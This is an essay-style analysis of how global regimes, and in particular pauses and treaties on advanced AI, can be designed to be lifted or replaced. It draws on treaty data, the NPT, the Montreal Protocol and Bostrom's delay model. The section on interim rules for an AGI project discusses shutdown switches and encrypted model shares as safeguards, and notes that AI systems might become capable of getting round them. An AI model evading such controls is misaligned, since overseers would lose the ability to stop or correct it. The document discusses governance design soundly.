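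Whether this leads to lasting control depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If the leaders have a 20 per cent chance of losing control in each period, they have about an 11 per cent chance of keeping it for ten periods. If the risk halves each period, from 20 per cent to 10, 5 and so on, they have about a 65 per cent chance of never losing control. Past rulers have often extended their power for a while, but none has kept reducing the risk like this. MacAskill thinks AI might make it possible by protecting governments from rebellion, surprise and their own mistakes.

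The same process could also make a short pause grow into a long one. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines the leading country pausing AI development for a month, then deciding it needs another month, then several more. Each decision would draw on newer evidence and better advice from AI. One reader warned that people who oppose a long pause would, with some reason, see a short one as a slippery slope. Unlike a ban with no end date, though, the pause would end unless someone kept deciding to extend it.

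### Too long or too soon?

Bostrom's model makes it possible to compare the two errors. It counts only the interests of people alive now, who have an average of 40 years left, so their yearly death rate *m* is 1/40. After a safe launch of superintelligence, better medicine would cut the rate to *n*, or 1/1,400. A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*, and safety research reduces that probability at a continuous rate *r*. The delay that maximises average remaining life is

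(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)].

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, so *r* is about 0.105. The best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be 3.9 years. If it cut the risk by only 1 per cent a year, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile, because the deaths during any delay would outweigh the gain in safety.

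Carlsmith objects to leaving out future generations. A simple way to include them is to ask how likely humanity is to survive both the delay and the launch. For the last column below, we use his rough figure of 0.1 per cent a year for the risk that another catastrophe ends humanity's prospects, and we assume that a safe launch would remove that risk.

| Delay | Average years left for people alive now | Chance that humanity comes through |
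|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 50% |
| 9.4 years | 910 | 81% |
| 30 years | 670 | 95% |
| 100 years | 150 | 90% |

A 30-year delay is slightly worse than launching at once for people alive now, but even a century's delay is far better for humanity as a whole. People who disagree about how long a ban should last may therefore agree about the danger and differ only over whose interests count. The best delay also depends on the death rate. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5 per cent a year is too high and uses 0.75 per cent, roughly today's global rate. That raises the best delay in the first column from 9.4 years to about 20, though the death rate among people alive now would rise as they aged.

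A ban meant to last 9.4 years might never end, in which case people alive now would live their ordinary 40 more years. The ban would still give them a longer average remaining life than launching at once if the chance of permanence were below about 24 per cent. But if the launch risk started at 20 per cent instead of 50, the best delay would be only eight months and would add less than one year to their average remaining life. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance that the delay became permanent would outweigh the gain.

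Counting future generations makes the result less sensitive to the risk that a ban becomes permanent. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the 9.4-year ban would be worthwhile as long as the chance of it becoming permanent was below about 38 per cent, even if a permanent ban were as bad as extinction. Most people would consider a permanent ban much less bad, since billions of people would go on living ordinary lives and their descendants might still find a way to lift it.

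The timing of a pause could matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of general intelligence, because they could then run tests on that system. He would move quickly until that point and pause briefly before full deployment. Scher and colleagues think that would be reckless, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and because once a dangerous system exists, states must control its use as well as its training. If they are right, waiting for the ideal moment could mean pausing too late.

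A strong reason to accept some delay is that a ban kept too long can still be lifted, whereas a fatal launch can't be undone. But this assumes that somebody will still be able to lift the ban. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place by refusing to agree to a change. If the two instead had to renew a pause every month, either could end it. Even if each were 95 per cent likely to renew each time, independently of the other, the pause would have only about a 29 per cent chance of lasting a year.

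## Can a global regime be designed so that it can be replaced?

If either the United States or China could end a pause by refusing to renew it, the pause would be easy to lift but might end too soon. The drafters of any global regime face a similar trade-off when they write its clauses on leaving, ending and changing it, and they have to decide before anybody knows how well the rules will work over time.

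### What treaties already provide

Few treaties bind their members for ever. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Seventy per cent let a member withdraw, and 19 per cent had an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend some of its duties without leaving. Only 13 had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no end date.

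More than half of the agreements studied in Koremenos's *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) had a fixed term. According to *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), states choose fixed terms more often when they are unsure what an agreement will bring them and when they dislike risk, and less often when fixed terms are costly.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is one of Koremenos's examples. It propped up the price of coffee by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. A fixed term settled the dispute, because a country unhappy with its quota could renegotiate it a few years later. Members set new quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. She also doubts that the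 United States would have joined a permanent cartel.

Fixed terms may speed up the first negotiation too. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. Part of that gap could be because states make their most important agreements permanent and argue longer about them.

This evidence applies only partly to global regimes. Many international agreements have just two parties, which Koremenos notes may make them easier to replace. The coffee negotiators also argued about the size of quotas, not whether to have them, so by Krasner's test they changed the rules within a regime rather than replacing it.

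### Leaving a decayed regime and leaving a sound one

The simplest way to make a regime replaceable is to include a clause that lets any member withdraw. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, calculated that between 1975 and 2004 a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. Exits were still rare compared with the 32,021 ratifications since 1945. Of the 265 treaties that states concluded in the late 1940s, 14 per cent had lost at least one member, a larger share than among later treaties. Helfer suggests that states may be abandoning outdated treaties, or that treaties have something like a shelf life, but the older treaties have also had more time to lose members.

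Helfer describes a trade-off in how easy drafters make it to leave a treaty. If leaving is easy, more states will join, and they may accept deeper commitments because they can get out if the treaty turns out badly. But members may then leave whenever the rules become inconvenient, and the others, expecting this, will invest less in complying. If leaving is too hard, some states will never join, and members may break the rules instead of leaving.

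The central difficulty is that a clause that lets members leave a decayed regime also lets them leave a sound one. Go back to the licensing regime, which prevented 10 units of harm at a cost of 4 in its early years, and 3 units at a cost of 5 by year 30. Suppose the harm spreads evenly over all 100 states, and each state's licensing prevents an equal part of it. These are the gains and losses for one state:

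| | It leaves alone | The regime ends for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Early years | +0.039 | −0.06 |
| Year 30 | +0.0497 | +0.02 |

A state gains by being the only one to leave, whether or not the regime has decayed, because it saves the cost of complying while the other 99 go on protecting it. Its wish to leave is therefore very weak evidence of whether the regime has decayed. Its vote on releasing every state is much better evidence, because a state that only wants a free ride will vote to keep the rules for the others.

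A withdrawal clause can be nearly useless when a regime's value comes from sharing rules. A state that leaves alone goes from 100 units to 31, so it will stay even if the rules have decayed badly. The same clause can be too generous for another kind of regime.

Notice periods help keep members from leaving over temporary disputes. Suppose one government wants to leave because of a dispute that costs it 10 units a year and will end in two years. Another wants to leave because the rules have decayed and will cost it 3 units a year permanently. If leaving requires two years' notice, the first government gains nothing by leaving, but the second still gains about 54 units in present value, compared with 60 if it could leave immediately. Notice can't deter a free rider, though, because the incentive to let others bear the costs is permanent.

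The Paris climate agreement bars a state from giving notice of withdrawal for its first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. Huikuri (2023) notes that the country was out for just 107 days. The second American exit, in January 2026, took only a year because the three-year bar had expired.

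Restrictions like these may even attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal. This seems to conflict with the view that easy exit encourages states to join, but it makes sense if governments worry more about other members leaving than about being stuck in the treaty themselves.

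An escape clause lets a member deal with a crisis without leaving. Under GATT, a government could temporarily protect an industry that imports were hurting, but it had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation, which discouraged overuse. Escape clauses work well for keeping a sound regime together during a shock, but they do much less to address decay. They may prolong it, because the governments with the strongest complaints can get relief for themselves and stop pressing for reform.

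### Fixed terms and sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, the rules expire on a set date unless members vote together to renew them, so those who want to keep the rules have to find the votes. If changing the licensing regime takes 75 of the 100 votes, 26 states can preserve bad rules. Requiring 75 votes for renewal would instead let that many states end good rules, or demand favours for not doing so. A simple majority for renewal reduces both dangers.

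Legislators usually renew laws and agencies that have expiry dates. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Texas has set expiry dates for its state agencies since 1977. It has abolished about 40 outright and moved the work of about 50 more elsewhere, but has kept the large majority. Renewal isn't necessarily a failure, since many of the agencies were presumably worth keeping, and legislators often changed them when they renewed them.

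Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for global regimes. The nearest figure comes from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who found that only four of 218 defunct international organisations expired on a date set in their founding treaty. That is weak evidence of how well such dates work, because few organisations may have had one.

The rules that expire aren't always the bad ones. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, though most Americans supported it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and ended in February 2026. The coffee cartel's quotas lapsed in 1989 after members failed to agree on new ones, and prices fell sharply. Koremenos regards the end of the cartel as a success, like a patient who stops going to hospital because a broken limb has healed, but many coffee farmers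 would have disagreed.

### How a 25-year treaty became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most members from acquiring nuclear weapons and obliges the five it recognises as nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. When states drafted it in the 1960s, some countries without the weapons, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to renounce them forever under an untested treaty. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes the result as a compromise in which a conference, held twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

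*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) predicts this solution for states that can't yet tell how an agreement will divide its benefits. They try it for a while and renegotiate once they know. But the clause let the 1995 conference decide only how long to extend the treaty, not rewrite the text or end the treaty at once.

Many countries without nuclear weapons were wary of a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because they thought regular reviews and periodic decisions on extension were their only leverage over the nuclear powers, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. One alternative was to extend the treaty for another 25 years. South Africa identified another option, successive fixed periods, as the Arms Control Association recounts in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, but few other countries took it up. Rauf and Johnson (1995) count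 some 80 countries that backed indefinite extension in the opening debate and ten that opposed it. Canada then collected signatures in support of indefinite extension from more than half of the parties.

A simple majority was enough to make the NPT permanent, but the parties wanted to avoid a vote. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell 2020) describes the package that allowed them to do so. A Canadian ambassador called its aim "permanence with accountability". Members would hold stronger reviews every five years. They also set goals, including concluding a nuclear test ban treaty by September 1996 and holding talks on ending the production of material for bombs. A resolution endorsed a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

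The NPT became permanent, but the accountability was weaker. States finished the text of the test ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. They have concluded no treaty on bomb material, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended in deadlock, each over a single regional issue, as Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process is becoming irrelevant. The countries without nuclear weapons could use the leverage of a deadline only once, and they gave it up in exchange for promises they had no similar way to enforce.

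They may still have made the right choice. A second 25-year term would have run out in 2020, between two conferences at which members couldn't agree on a closing document. If they had also failed to agree on an extension, they could have lost a treaty that nearly all of them wanted to keep. The founders had provided for one chance to reconsider, and it came at an unusually good time, soon after the Cold War.

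### Interim rules for an AI project

A deadline is harder to use if one member becomes much stronger before then. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence becomes, in effect, a world government. They would prefer a coalition of democratic countries to run it under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years. Designing good institutions for such a world is very hard, and people will probably do it better after more thought and with help from AI. Intelsat's founders made an interim agreement of this kind in 1964.

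Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty. The treaty would require definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, while amendments and other major decisions would need two-thirds.

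Whoever holds power at the renegotiation might refuse to give it up. *AGI and World Government* says the project might choose to return power to others, but "that would be the project's choice". Under the draft treaty, the United States could block any amendment with its own votes. The United States agreed to a smaller share of Intelsat partly because it wanted other countries to use and pay for the system. A government that controlled superintelligence might not need other countries, so it might not have a similar reason to give up power.

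How powerful states expect to become also affects what they will sign. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to gain power gives up some freedom to demand a better deal later when it accepts terms that make leaving harder. A promise to renegotiate may therefore suit the strongest member best, even though it looks like protection for the weaker ones.

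Whether the strongest member accepts a permanent settlement depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose it values the interim rules at 60 and a fair settlement at 40. If the interim rules continue until everyone agrees on new ones, it will refuse the settlement, which recreates the joint-decision trap. If failure would leave it with only 20, it will accept, but the others must be able to impose that outcome on a member that has become far stronger than they are.

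The draft treaty's one physical safeguard is to place half of the project's computing power outside the United States. The proposal that Forethought published with it goes further by giving the leaders of every founding member switches to shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, which could be used only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would be more convincing than a date in a treaty, at least until the project had systems capable of getting round them. Setting the switches to operate automatically on the deadline, unless the founders had agreed on new rules, would tie the shutdown to the renegotiation.

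### Changing the rules by majority

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has neither a general right of veto nor an expiry date. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to end this use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline forward to 1996.

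They could act so quickly because the protocol separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the controls on a chemical already on the list. The parties must first seek consensus. If they can't reach it, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision then binds every party without national ratification, normally six months after the party receives notice. Scientific and technical panels report at least every four years, so the parties have regular occasions to reconsider.

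The parties have always made adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out. But the problem was unusually easy in some ways, because chemical companies developed substitutes at a tolerable cost.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. For example, the Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. When it took effect in 2019, it applied only to the countries that had accepted it. The founders let a majority set the pace of the regime, but each state kept the right to refuse when the regime's scope was extended.

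A similar clause would let the licensing regime raise its threshold for all 100 members at once, so no state would have to go first. But the clause might not let members drop the licensing principle altogether, which the most serious decay could require. The double majority can also block a popular change. If 30 states contained most of the installations and formed one of the two groups, 15 of them could stop a reform that the other 85 states wanted.

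Binding majorities are also dangerous, because if 67 of 100 states adopt worse rules, the 33 that opposed them must apply those rules too, and no state is left using the old rules to show that they were better. The Montreal Protocol lets a party leave on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but its members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a dissatisfied government may lose more by leaving than by complying.

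### Keeping an alternative alive

The devices so far help states leave or change old rules, but they don't supply better ones. One way to get better rules is to let several institutions cover the same subject. In Cato Unbound, the political scientist Daniel Drezner describes two possible outcomes. Institutions might improve to avoid losing powerful members to one another, or they might produce a "tragedy of the institutional commons", in which nobody solves problems that need everyone's co-operation. Drezner suspects that the second outcome will be as common as the first.

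Competition from a rival institution pushes a regime to improve only if both are trying to attract the same states. After leaving the International Whaling Commission in 1992, Iceland joined other whaling countries in founding the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission. The new commission gave them somewhere to co-operate, but most members of the older one opposed whaling and had no wish to win them back.

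The founding treaty could allow small-scale alternatives within the regime by letting a few members try different rules for a set period, much as Romano proposes for banking. This right would be stronger if a trial went ahead unless two-thirds of the members objected, since a trial that needs everyone's approval will rarely test anything the majority dislikes. But the right would be unacceptable where one state's mistake could kill people everywhere.

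Both arrangements sacrifice some of the benefit of shared rules while the main regime is still sound. In the earlier example of shared rules, 100 states using the same rules get a total of 10,000 units a year. If 20 of them use different rules that are equally good, the total falls by 3,200. If licences keep half their value under the other group's rules, it falls by 1,600 instead. A trial in five states, with the same partial recognition, reduces the total by 475.

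Suppose the members pay this for 30 years, after which the alternative is worth 30 units more to each state, or 3,000 in all. Ignoring interest, the trial has to bring a full switch forward by nearly five years to recover its cost, while the 20-state bloc has to bring it forward by 16 years.

### The devices in the licensing regime

With no devices at all, 36 of the 100 states have to leave together before they do better than those that stay. Each device changes a different part of the problem:

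| Device | States that must leave together | Reversal cost | Working alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal clause that forbids penalties | 36, instead of 46 with a penalty of 20 | Little change | None |
| Fixed term, renewable by majority | None, if renewal fails | Lower, if firms plan for the date | None |
| Two-thirds vote that binds everyone | None, but 67 must agree | Lower, because two sets of rules needn't overlap | None |
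| Half-value recognition of other licences | 21 | Lower during the change | None by itself |
| Trial in five states, with recognition | 16 more | Lower, because others can copy tested rules | Small |
| Rival bloc of 20, with recognition | 1 more | Lower, for the same reason | Substantial |

Dates lower the reversal cost mainly by giving firms warning. Suppose equipment lasts 20 years and firms replace a twentieth of it every year. If the rules changed unexpectedly, firms would have to scrap equipment with, on average, half its life left. If they knew the date ten years ahead and could buy replacements that met both sets of rules, only the older half of the equipment would be unsuitable, and it would have a quarter of its life left on average. The loss would fall by three-quarters. But if firms knew only that the rules might change on a certain date, and not what the new rules would require,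 they could put off building.

Drafters could also prevent two treaties from running side by side. Helfer notes that when a state ratifies certain revised labour conventions, it automatically leaves the old ones. A 1931 convention on road signals was to end if fewer than five parties remained. The licensing treaty could likewise end when its membership fell below 60, which would spare the last states from maintaining rules that most others had abandoned. If the threshold were too high, though, a temporary quarrel could end a sound regime.

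For ordinary licensing rules, a small permanent trial and a binding two-thirds vote would work well together. The trial would give members evidence and a tested statute, and the vote would let them adopt that statute without waiting for one another. The founders would have to accept that a future majority could overrule them, which governments may find easier before they know who will be in the minority. If a single lax state could use the technology to cause a global disaster, members would have to do without the trial and vote on untested rules.
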